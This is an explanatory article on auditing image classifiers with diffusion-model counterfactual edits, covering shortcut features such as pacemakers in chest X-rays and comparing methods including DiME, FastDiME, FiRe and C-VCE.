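# Auditing image classifiers with diffusion-model counterfactual edits

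## What a counterfactual edit is and how a diffusion model makes one

An image classifier assigns a photograph or a scan to a class, such as "labrador" or "enlarged heart". Its accuracy on test images measures how often its predictions are right, but not which image features lead to them. One way to find out is to make a small, realistic change to an image and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. Since 2022 researchers have made such changes with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise from random noise.

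A classifier trained to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays may rely on pacemakers instead. Pacemakers are a common treatment for heart disease, so they often appear in images with the diagnosis, and they are easier to detect than the disease. A classifier that relies on them will do well on test images where the two occur together, but poorly on patients who have an enlarged heart and no pacemaker. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, using CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays with diagnostic labels. The more strongly pacemakers were correlated with cardiomegaly in the training images, the more the predictions changed when an edit added or removed a pacemaker.

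Comparing accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers would not answer the question, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers tend to appear on X-rays that also carry certain text markers, a gap in accuracy could be due to either the device or the text. Heat maps highlight the pixels that influence a prediction most, but the highlighted region may contain both the device and the heart. An edit that removes the pacemaker gets closer to an answer, provided that it changes nothing else.

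The pacemaker is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. Grass can be a shortcut for sheep, and a surgeon's ink marks for a malignant skin lesion. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) documents a similar case. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, and classifiers for pneumothorax did worse once the researchers excluded images that showed a drain. A shortcut can also be a trait of the patient, such as age or sex. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour and Fouhey, 2020) reports that networks can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96 and age with one above 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the training images for heart failure came mostly from older patients, ordinary training reached only 0.66, compared with 0.84 for a method designed to block the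 shortcut. Painting over one spot can't remove age from an X-ray, which is a good reason to use a generator for the editing.

### The search for a small change

A counterfactual edit is a small, realistic change to a real image, made to see whether or how the audited classifier's prediction changes. The idea comes from work on explaining automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling a person refused a loan by a bank's algorithm what would have had to be different, for instance that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to an offer. Such a statement describes only the algorithm, so it can be true even if income has no bearing on who repays. People can use it without inspecting the algorithm's internal workings.

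To find the change, Wachter and colleagues turn training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights; here the weights stay fixed and the input moves. For an input $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wanted output $y'$, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The squared term penalises a prediction that is still far from the wanted one, and $d$ penalises distance from the original. In practice one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to $y'$. Starting from different random points can lead to different solutions, so a single input can have several counterfactuals. For images, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the same objective as a weighted sum of a classification loss and a distance:

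$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x).$$

The choice of $d$ strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues tested a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search for a student with an average predicted grade returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, a variable that can only be 0 or 1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, some of the solutions had grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Dividing each term by that variable's spread in the data brought the grades back into a believable range. As a default, they suggest a sum of absolute differences, each divided by the variable's typical deviation from its median, because minimizing such a sum tends to leave most variables unchanged.

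So even with three variables, the search can return a student who could not exist. An image has tens of thousands of variables, and there the same search usually finds an adversarial perturbation, a change that flips the prediction but shows a person nothing meaningful. Tiny, invisible adjustments to many pixels are enough. Wachter and colleagues call the standard definition of such a perturbation, the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, likewise call the two "formally equivalent" and say the difference lies in semantics. For several popular methods, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which a counterfactual method and an adversarial one coincide, and derive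 upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can otherwise be.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) sets three requirements for an edited image: the classifier should assign it to the target class with high probability, it should look like a natural image, and it should stay close to the original. In the objective, the classification loss covers the first requirement and the distance term covers the third. Neither term enforces realism, and an adversarial perturbation scores very well on both. The generator supplies the missing constraint that the image look natural.

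Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples differently. They require a counterfactual to turn the image into a true example of the target class, whereas an adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the image's true class. This makes sense for explanations but fits auditing less well. An edit that erases a pacemaker, leaves the heart enlarged and flips the prediction would not count as a counterfactual, because the diagnosis has not changed, yet it is exactly what an auditor hopes to find. For an audit, it matters more whether a person can interpret the change.

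An auditor can use a class-flipping edit to find out which changes flip a classifier's prediction, or an attribute edit to test whether changing a particular attribute shifts it. A class-flipping edit fixes the target class, say "no enlarged heart", and leaves open which features change: the heart may shrink, the pacemaker may vanish, or both. The auditor needs no prior suspicion, but somebody has to look at the result and work out what changed. With an attribute edit, the auditor removes the pacemaker, for example, and measures the shift in predicted probability. The auditor can average this shift over thousands of images, but has to have thought of pacemakers beforehand. The two kinds of edit also differ in what steers them. Weng and colleagues steer their attribute edits with a separate classifier trained to recognise pacemakers. They use the audited classifier only afterwards, to compare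 its predictions on the original and edited images.

An edit that flips a classifier's decision can show that the classifier relies on a feature, but not that it ignores one. Wachter and colleagues noticed this with race. If the smallest change that alters a decision includes a change of race, the decision depended on race. If it doesn't, the decision may still have depended on race, because a counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies. Similarly, an edit that shrinks the heart and keeps the pacemaker doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on pacemakers. Even inferring that the classifier relies on an edited feature requires assuming that the edit contains no unnecessary changes, which may not hold for a learned generator.

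### From noise to image

Besides CheXpert, two image collections are used repeatedly for testing. CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of faces, each with yes/no labels for 40 attributes such as smiling or young. ImageNet holds photographs in hundreds of classes, from dog breeds to dishes, many of them easy to confuse.

Before diffusion models, researchers made counterfactual edits realistic by using autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Diffusion models made the edits more realistic. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) reports that its method, DiME, had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 3.17 on the CelebA smile task, compared with 29.4 for the autoencoder method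 DiVE and 10.2 for the GAN method STEEX. A lower FID means the images are closer to real ones. Diffusion models also tend to cover more of the variety in the data, and a single diffusion model trained without labels can serve many classifiers. Augustin and colleagues note that one prominent GAN method has to retrain its generator for each classifier.

The usual formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins with a process that destroys images. At each of $T$ steps the process shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, with variance $\beta_t$ at step $t$. There is no need to go through the steps one by one, since a single formula leads from the clean image $x_0$ to its noisy version at any step:

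$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s),$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ is the cumulative signal level, which some later papers write without the bar. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0. Ho and colleagues scale pixels to lie between −1 and 1 and use 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step the original contributes less than one per cent of its value to each pixel.

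A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to undo the damage. Training picks a random image, a random step and random noise, mixes them by the formula above, and asks the network to predict the noise from the result; the loss is the squared error between predicted and true noise. Rearranging the formula turns a noise prediction into a guess at the clean image, the denoised estimate:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

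For example, suppose a pixel has a true value of 1 and the signal level is 0.64, which the schedule of Ho and colleagues reaches a little after step 200. The square roots of 0.64 and 1 − 0.64 are 0.8 and 0.6, so adding noise of 0.5 changes the pixel's value to 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network predicts noise of 0.4, the denoised estimate is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 1.075. The error of 0.1 in the predicted noise therefore causes an error of 0.075 in the pixel.

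The conversion factor is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which grows quickly with noise. At a signal level of 0.04 it is 4.9, so the same error in the prediction would change the pixel's value by almost half. At high noise, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the best single guess is their average. This is why denoised estimates look blurred early in generation.

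For this reason the sampler does not jump to the estimate. It takes a small step towards it and asks the network again. As *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) spells out, each step amounts to predicting the clean image and then drawing the next, less noisy image given that prediction. The draw comes from a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted sum of the estimate and the current image:

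$$\mu_t=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\beta_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0+\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t.$$

For the pixel above, the weights are about 0.009 and 0.990, so the mean moves only from 1.1 to 1.0995, and the sampler then adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of about 0.065. The network contributes almost nothing at any one step. The picture forms gradually over hundreds of steps, and something else can adjust the process at each of them.

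The model generates a new image by running these steps from pure noise. To edit an existing image, it adds only enough noise to leave the coarse structure intact, then denoises while steering the result toward the desired change. The amount of noise added is called the noise depth, and a greater depth allows larger changes.

Running diffusion on full-size images is slow. Latent diffusion, designed by Rombach and colleagues, first trains an autoencoder and then runs the diffusion on its compressed codes, called latents, instead of on pixels. Farid and colleagues use this design for counterfactual edits. The equations stay the same, with a latent $z$ in place of the image $x$. The diffusion model determines the content of the image, and the decoder adds the fine detail at the end. The audited classifier still needs an image as input, so a method that uses the classifier's gradient to steer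 the process has to decode the denoised estimate at every step.

### Guidance towards a class or a description

Guidance shifts each denoising step by a gradient so that the final image acquires a wanted property. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, take the gradient from a classifier. To draw images of class $y$, one multiplies the probability of each candidate next image by the probability $p(y\mid x_t)$ that the classifier gives it. The logarithm of the Gaussian for the next image is a quadratic, and over so short a step a straight line approximates the logarithm of the classifier's probability well. A quadratic plus a straight line is the same quadratic with its centre moved, so the whole correction reduces to a new mean:

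$$\mu \;\longrightarrow\; \mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ a strength that the user sets.

In theory, $s$ should be 1. With that setting on ImageNet, and a diffusion model trained without class labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50 per cent for the intended class, but they did not look like that class to a human. Raising $s$ to 10 increased the probability to nearly 100 per cent, made the images look like the intended class, and lowered the FID from 33.0 to 12.0. It also made the images less varied, as recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.65 to 0.44.

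Dhariwal and Nichol say they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, were less sure. Adversarial attacks also follow a classifier's gradient, and the usual quality scores, including FID, rely on an image classifier, so part of the measured improvement could be adversarial. This concern matters more in an audit than in image generation, because someone generating pictures of corgis can see whether a corgi is there, while an auditor does not know in advance which features should appear.

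The classifier in this scheme also has to work on half-noised images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on noisy images from the start. An audited classifier normally has not been trained this way, and retraining it on noisy images would produce a different network, which might rely on different shortcuts. DiME and its successors therefore apply the original classifier to a denoised version of the image.

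Ho and Salimans removed the classifier altogether. Their network receives the noisy image together with a condition $c$, such as a class label, and during training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. Sampling then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

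For the pixel at 1.1, suppose that the network predicts noise of 0.3 without the condition and 0.4 with it. The corresponding denoised estimates are 1.15 and 1.075. With $w=2$, the combined prediction is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the estimate drops to 0.925. The condition alone makes the estimated pixel darker, and guidance darkens it further. If both noise predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional, by Bayes' rule, to the gradient of a classifier for $c$. This relation is only approximate for a trained network, but it is why later work refers to the diffusion model's implicit classifier.

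The condition can also be text, which lets the auditor edit an attribute by describing it. But the audited classifier plays no part in such an edit, and the generator also changes whatever it associates with the description. *PRISM* (2025), which edits chest X-rays with a text-guided latent diffusion model, had this problem with pacemakers. In sample images, an edit that removed heart enlargement also removed the pacemaker, but kept other devices such as tubes and heart-monitor stickers. When the edit removed fluid around the lungs from an image that showed both conditions, the pacemaker stayed. The generator had learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts, presumably from its training images, and an auditor would suspect the same association in the classifier. If a classifier's prediction falls after such an edit, the auditor can't tell from the edit alone whether the change to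 the heart or the missing pacemaker caused it.

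## Steering the denoising with the classifier's gradient

In a class-flipping edit, the audited classifier, rather than a text prompt, steers the denoising. The guidance formula requires the classifier's gradient at the noisy image $x_t$, but an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean images, so its predictions and gradients are unreliable on a half-noised face.

One early answer was to use a classifier that can handle noise. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, introduced Diff-SCM, which starts with inversion: it runs the diffusion model deterministically in the noising direction to find the noise that encodes the original image. It then denoises from there, correcting the predicted noise at each step:

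$$\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t).$$

This is Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance, written as a correction to the noise instead of the mean. The inverted noise preserves information about the original, the gradient moves the image towards the new class, and the denoiser keeps the result looking like the training data. If the strength $s$ is too high, the edited image drifts too far from the original. Sanchez and Tsaftaris tried the method on handwritten digits and ImageNet, in a causal model with only two variables, the image and its class.

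The classifier $p_\phi$ takes noisy images as input and, according to Weng and colleagues, shares its encoder with the denoiser, which ties the method to one model. This is fine for seeing what a digit 3 would look like as an 8. But an auditor wants to examine a finished classifier, and edits steered by $p_\phi$ would show how $p_\phi$ behaves instead.

### DiME and the clean image at every step

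Jeanneret and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and gave it a different input. Their method, DiME, computes every gradient at a clean image that the diffusion model produces from the current noisy one. It works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original image $x$ up to the chosen noise depth. In the CelebA experiments this was step 60 of a 200-step schedule.
2. Take the current clean image $\tilde x_t$, which at the start is simply the original, and compute the gradient of a loss on it. The loss combines a class term and a perceptual term.
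3. Divide the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, use it to shift the mean of the next denoising step, and draw the next, slightly less noisy image.
4. Denoise a copy of that image all the way, without guidance. The result is the new $\tilde x_t$, and its only use is to supply the next gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left. If the final image does not flip the prediction, start again with a larger weight on the class term.

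The guided step is

$$\mu\;\longrightarrow\;\mu-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{\tilde x_t}\Big[\lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(\tilde x_t,y)+\lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(\tilde x_t,x)\Big].$$

The perceptual term compares the edited image with the original using features from a standard image-recognition network, so it penalizes a changed face much more than a small shift in pixels. Jeanneret and colleagues also add a weak penalty on the pixel difference between the noisy image and the original. For the class term, they use the negative of the target class's logit, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. Unlike the gradient of a log-probability, the gradient of a logit doesn't necessarily shrink as the probability approaches 1, so the guidance can keep changing the image long after the prediction has flipped.

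Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ replaces a much more demanding calculation. The loss depends on the clean image $\tilde x_t$, but the sampler can only adjust the noisy image $x_t$, so the chain rule requires multiplying the loss gradient by the derivative of $\tilde x_t$ with respect to $x_t$. Producing the clean image takes up to 59 successive passes through the denoising network, and backpropagation would have to keep the intermediate results of all of them in memory. Jeanneret and colleagues judged this too memory-intensive and used the noising formula instead. Solved for the clean image with the noise held fixed, the formula gives a derivative of $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. Raising a noisy pixel by 0.01 then raises the clean pixel by 0.0125 at a signal level of 0.64, and by 0.05 at a signal level of 0.04.

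The network predicts the noise from the noisy image, so changing that image also changes the prediction. Denoising may therefore remove a small adjustment that resembles noise, leaving the clean image unchanged. The rescaled gradient ignores this because it treats the noise as fixed and all adjustments alike. Jeanneret and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that the model learns its denoising process to match the noising process, so a formula for one should roughly hold for the other.

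DiME also makes a second approximation. Denoising is random, so the same noisy image can lead to many clean ones, and the proper loss is an average over them. DiME draws a single clean image per step and relies on the errors averaging out over the 60 steps. When Jeanneret and colleagues plotted the target-class probability of these clean images, it rose on average, but individual runs fluctuated at first and settled only at about step 20 (steps count down).

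They then tested how much the choice of gradient matters on a small random subset of CelebA validation images. They compared the full method with four variants: one that takes the gradient directly at the noisy image, one that takes it at the original image at every step, one that stops guiding when the classifier's prediction first flips, and one with no guidance.

| Where the gradient comes from | Flip rate | Mean target-class probability of flipped images | FID (lower is more realistic) |
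|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image from the current step (DiME) | 97.9% | 0.92 | 50.2 |
| The same, but guidance ends at the first flip | 97.3% | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Original image | 70.0% | 0.86 | 98.9 |
| Noisy image | 19.7% | 0.70 | 50.5 |
| No guidance | 8.6% | 0.74 | 53.2 |

Noising and denoising a face without guidance already flips about one prediction in twelve. The gradient at the noisy image adds only 11 percentage points to that, so an ordinary classifier is close to useless as a guide on noisy input. The original image's gradient does much better, but it takes no account of the changes already made and keeps pushing in the direction that was right at the start. Its FID is about twice that of every other variant. (All the FIDs here are far above the 3.17 that DiME reached on the full smile task, because the score is biased upwards for small samples. They are comparable only with one another.)

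Stopping at the first flip barely lowers the flip rate but leaves the images only just across the decision boundary. The full method's flip rate stayed between 97.6% and 98.2% over five random seeds. This shows that the gradient at a clean image effectively changes predictions, but not that the changes are meaningful to people.

Restarting with a larger class weight also helps. With the weight fixed at 8, 10 or 15, the flip rate was 80.1%, 88.0% or 97.7% respectively, and the FID rose from 22.9 to 25.9. Trying the weights in order and keeping the first success gave a flip rate of 97.9% with an FID of 22.5, since most images needed only the lowest weight. Dhariwal and Nichol had found the opposite relation in image generation, where stronger guidance lowered the FID. Jeanneret and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but one possible reason is that DiME starts from a partly noised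 photograph rather than pure noise. They also observe that too strong a gradient adds patterns that the diffusion model does not treat as noise and turns into artifacts, and that the classifier may happen to respond to these artifacts.

The main drawback is the running time. Each guided step needs a clean image, which takes a nested run of unguided steps, so the number of passes through the denoising network grows with the square of the number of steps. A run from step 60 needs 60 guided steps and 59 + 58 + … + 1 unguided ones, for a total of 1,830 passes. Jeanneret and colleagues give a figure of about 1,800 per edit, and a failed attempt means repeating the whole run.

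### Replacing the nested run with one estimate

Weng and colleagues removed the nested denoising run in their method, FastDiME. The network already predicts the noise at every step, and a simple formula converts that prediction into an estimate of the denoised image. FastDiME computes the gradients at this estimate and applies them to the noisy image without backpropagating through the denoiser. Each step therefore needs only one pass through the denoising network, so computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

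In the FastDiME paper's timing test, DiME took 12 hours 10 minutes to edit the smile in 1,000 CelebA images, using a single 16 GB graphics card and batches of five. FastDiME took 46 minutes, or 36 without the mask that confines its edits to part of the image. The advertised 20-fold speed-up therefore applies to the unmasked version, and with the mask it is about 16-fold. Both figures fall short of the thirtyfold saving in denoising passes, presumably because the classifier and the perceptual network still have to run at every step. Both methods used about 1.6 GB of memory.

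Weng and colleagues' survey of earlier work attributes DiME's computational demands to backpropagation through the whole diffusion process, but DiME's rescaling avoids that calculation. Their own description of the algorithm correctly identifies the nested denoising as the bottleneck. Backpropagation is practical when it goes through only one pass, which they also tested using GMD, a guidance method originally designed to generate human motion. GMD computes the gradient at the denoised estimate and sends it back through the denoiser. It took 1 hour 46 minutes for the same 1,000 images and needed 4.2 GB.

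On a subset of CelebA, with the same mask settings for both methods, FastDiME flipped 99.7% of predictions and GMD flipped 88.1%, even though GMD's gradient is more exact. Weng and colleagues attribute this to noise in GMD's gradients. The class weights inherited from DiME may also have suited GMD less well, because a backpropagated gradient differs in size from one applied directly. Under either explanation, ignoring the denoiser's response seems to have done little harm to FastDiME's flip rate.

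Another weakness of the denoised estimate is that early on it is roughly a blurred average of the clean images that DiME's nested run might have produced. Weng and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an average fluctuates less than a single random draw. In a two-dimensional toy problem with two classes, FastDiME reached the target class faster and by a more direct path than DiME or GMD, on average over 100 runs.

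But the gradient at an average image generally differs from the average of the gradients at the individual images. Suppose half of the possible clean faces have an open mouth and half a closed one. Their average has a smear where the mouth should be, and the classifier wasn't trained on smeared mouths. So although the estimate is free of noise, early in the process it is still unlike the images the classifier was built for.

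How much this matters depends on the cue. Weng and colleagues argue that shortcuts tend to be localised and not very sensitive to blur, which is plausible for a pacemaker. A fine-texture cue would give little gradient while the estimate is blurred, and by the time the estimate sharpens, only small changes are still possible. On faces, switching to the estimate raised the FID slightly, from 3.17 to 4.18 for smiling and from 4.15 to 4.82 for age, while flip rates stayed at 97% or above.

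On medical images, the edits were closer to the originals and had better FIDs than DiME's, but they changed the classifier's probability for the edited feature less. The change was 0.76 instead of 0.80 for pacemakers, 0.22 instead of 0.25 for chest drains, and 0.37 instead of 0.52 for ruler marks next to skin lesions. The mask does not explain the pacemaker gap, as the unmasked version reached only 0.75. These losses are modest given that the method cuts computation time from a night to less than an hour.

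### Refinement at a single noise level

Both DiME and FastDiME follow the usual path from noisy to clean, so the room for change shrinks as they go. Early steps can alter almost anything, including what should stay the same, and late steps can hardly alter anything. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, published in August 2026, abandon this path. FiRe noises the image once, to an intermediate level, and makes all its changes there. The noisy image is a simple mixture,

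$$z=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon,\qquad t=0.4,$$

so it is 60 per cent photograph and 40 per cent noise. The ratio of image to noise is the same as at a signal level of about 0.69 in the notation used so far.

FiRe gets a clean image for the classifier from a different kind of generator, Pixel Mean Flow, which learns to predict a clean image from a noisy one in a single pass. This is meant to give images as sharp as those from DiME's nested run with as little computation as FastDiME's estimate. In each round, FiRe computes the loss on the current clean image, sends the gradient back through the predictor to the noisy image, adjusts the noisy image, and predicts a new clean one. Unlike DiME's gradient, FiRe's therefore includes how the generator's output changes when the noisy image changes. FiRe also normalises the gradient before using it, so the gradient's size is no longer a problem.

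The strength of the push varies from round to round. Zeng and colleagues use a base strength $\eta$ of 0.02, at most $K=15$ rounds and a stopping threshold $P$ of 0.85. The first push, in round 0, has a fixed strength of $0.3\,\eta$, or 0.006. In every later round $k$ the strength is

$$\eta_k=\eta\cdot\frac{k}{K-1}\cdot\frac{P-p_k}{P},$$

where $p_k$ is the classifier's current probability for the target class. It is zero once $p_k$ exceeds $P$. Halfway through, at $k=7$, an image with a probability of 0.425 gets a strength of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. After the first push, stubborn images receive stronger pushes as the rounds go by, and easy ones receive weaker pushes as they near the threshold. As soon as the probability reaches 0.85, FiRe stops and returns the image. Over 99% of the successful edits needed no more than 10 rounds.

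FiRe also restricts where it edits. After each round, it finds the pixels with the greatest influence on the target class's score and keeps the largest connected patch of them. The editable region of the noisy image can only grow, so that half-finished changes can be completed. A second mask, with soft edges, determines which changes appear in the clean image. Zeng and colleagues manually set the share of pixels to select for each task: 5% for smiling, 12% for age and 20% for pacemakers. This limits FiRe's usefulness for auditing, because someone searching for an unknown shortcut doesn't know how large it is.

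The tests covered smiling and age on CelebA and its higher-resolution version, CelebA-HQ, and pacemaker removal on CheXpert at 512 × 512 pixels. Zeng and colleagues used the classifiers and protocol from earlier work for the faces, and reran every method with one common classifier for the X-rays. On CheXpert, all of FiRe's and FastDiME's edits flipped the prediction, compared with 97.7% of DiME's. FiRe's FID was 17.4, compared with 29.2 for FastDiME and 51.7 for DiME.

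The closest competitor was *MaskDiME* (2026), an earlier method by four of the same researchers that adds changing masks to guided denoising. It also flipped every prediction on CheXpert and had an FID of 22.0. On CelebA smiles, FiRe and MaskDiME had nearly the same FID (0.69 and 0.71), but FiRe's edits changed fewer other facial attributes, an average of 1.71 per image compared with 2.78.

FiRe's clearest gain is in speed. It made 1,000 smile edits in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as *MaskDiME* on the same hardware and with an eighth of the arithmetic. FastDiME's 46 minutes come from a different test, so they aren't directly comparable. FiRe's time excludes training a separate predictor for each dataset, which took 20.4 hours on four accelerators for CelebA, whereas several older methods can reuse published diffusion models. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 edits over *MaskDiME*,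 so an auditor would have to make nearly 100,000 edits to recover the training time.

An experiment on CelebA-HQ smiles shows what the parts contribute. With the new predictor, a single guided update flipped 41.6% of predictions. Fifteen updates along the usual path from noisy to clean flipped 90.3%, with an FID of 31.5, and the changes spread into the hair and background. Keeping the noise level fixed raised the flip rate to 95.2% and lowered the FID to 19.1. FiRe's masks then lowered the FID to 4.0, and the variable strength and early stopping together lowered it to 2.0. The masks reduced FID more than the fixed noise level did, but some of that reduction is almost automatic, since FID compares edited images with originals and a mask copies most of the original back in.

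Early stopping also weakens the edit's effect on the classifier. In the same experiment, turning it off raised a score for how decisively the classifier's output moves from the old class to the new one, from 0.62 to 0.66. Without masks or variable strength, the score had been 0.88. On CelebA, FiRe also did worse than some older methods, including FastDiME on smiling, on a score that compares attribute changes in the edits with correlations in the data. Zeng and colleagues present this as a consequence of their goal of making the smallest change that suffices. That goal is a drawback for an audit because a classifier may rely on several cues, and an edit that stops as soon as altering one of them changes the prediction leaves the others untouched.

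### A classifier inside the diffusion model

The methods so far present a clean image to an existing classifier. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (July 2026), Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues instead build a classifier into the denoising network, which normally takes noisy input. They justify this by arguing that existing methods depend on external classifiers that must cope with noise. That is true of guidance as Dhariwal and Nichol designed it, but not of DiME or FastDiME, as they acknowledge when describing DiME.

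The C-VCE method works on compressed latents and places a concept layer in the middle of the denoising network. The first half of the network summarises the noisy latent, and a small classifier turns this summary into probabilities for named concepts, such as smiling or young. The second half predicts the noise from the concepts and the rest of the summary. Training combines the usual noise-prediction loss with a loss that penalises wrong concept predictions, so every training image needs concept labels.

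To make an edit, the user overwrites the concept values, for instance by setting smiling from 0 to 1. The network then predicts the noise twice, once with the new values and once with those it infers itself, and exaggerates the difference as in classifier-free guidance. A mask computed from a classifier's gradient at the denoised estimate marks the region that may change. Outside it, C-VCE replaces the predicted noise with

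$$\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

which is exactly the noise that would have turned the original latent $x$ into the current one. Denoising with it leads back to the original, so the rest of the picture stays in place, and the whole edit takes a single pass from noisy to clean.

Oueslati and colleagues tested C-VCE only on CelebA and only against the latent-space version of the method by Augustin and colleagues. They tried five guidance strengths for each method and compared the best settings. When they added smiles, C-VCE's edits were closer to the originals, with a mean pixel difference of 0.0156, compared with 0.0227 for the other method. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's edits and 3.8% of the other method's. The other method flipped slightly more predictions (99.8% compared with 97.9%) and preserved identity slightly better. At higher strengths, its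 images deteriorated badly, with glowing teeth and white patches, while C-VCE's changed smoothly.

Oueslati and colleagues measured these flips with an external classifier, and it is doubtful whether C-VCE explains that classifier at all. The overwritten concept values drive the edit in C-VCE, whereas DiME and FiRe use the audited classifier's gradient, so replacing the classifier can change their edits. An external classifier could at most influence C-VCE's mask, and the description is inconsistent about whether it does: in the overview figure, the mask's gradient comes from an external classifier, but the formula uses the probability of the concept itself. If the external classifier predicts "smiling" after the edit, this confirms that the edit worked but doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the teeth, the cheeks or something else that changed along with them.

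C-VCE also gives an incomplete account of its built-in classifier. During training, the second half of the network receives the true concept labels and learns what images with those labels look like. An edit therefore shows what the generator associates with "smiling", which may differ from the evidence the small classifier uses. In practice, C-VCE makes attribute edits, since the user names the concept beforehand. An auditor could then run any classifier on the edited images, much as Weng and colleagues do with their pacemaker edits.

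Another experiment points to a difficulty with that use. Oueslati and colleagues used both methods to try to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. The competitor succeeded in 74.8% of cases, often with visible artifacts. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% and left the faces largely unchanged, because it had learned that the two attributes exclude each other. The researchers count this in C-VCE's favour because its edits stay consistent with the data, but an auditor needs images in which the shortcut appears without the label, or the label without the shortcut.

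## Keeping the edit from becoming an adversarial perturbation

Giving the classifier a clean image makes its gradient usable, but the gradient may still point to changes that nobody can see. Augustin and colleagues show this with a Swin Transformer, an accurate ImageNet classifier that was not trained to resist attacks. They steered a photograph of a ladybug towards the class "weevil", computing the gradient at the denoised estimate. The classifier gave the result a 0.99 probability of being a weevil, although the picture had hardly changed. A ringlet butterfly steered towards "monarch" reached 0.47, again with little visible change. The diffusion model did not prevent this because an almost untouched photograph already looks realistic.

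Changes too small to see can together reverse a classifier's prediction, as a rough calculation shows. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. On a scale from −1 to 1, one grey level is about 0.008. Suppose that changing one value by 1 shifts the log-odds of the target class by only 0.01. Moving every value by one grey level in the direction that favours the target class then shifts the log-odds by about 15, enough to raise its probability from 0.1 per cent to above 99.9. Denoising should erase such fine patterns, but guidance adds new ones at every step, including the last few, when little denoising is left to remove them.

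The problem also occurs in medical images. In *More examples of DR DVCs generated from healthy fundus images*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) steered photographs of healthy retinas towards diabetic eye disease. Edits guided by an ordinary classifier's gradient showed no lesions, or fewer and weaker ones than edits guided wholly or partly by an adversarially robust classifier.

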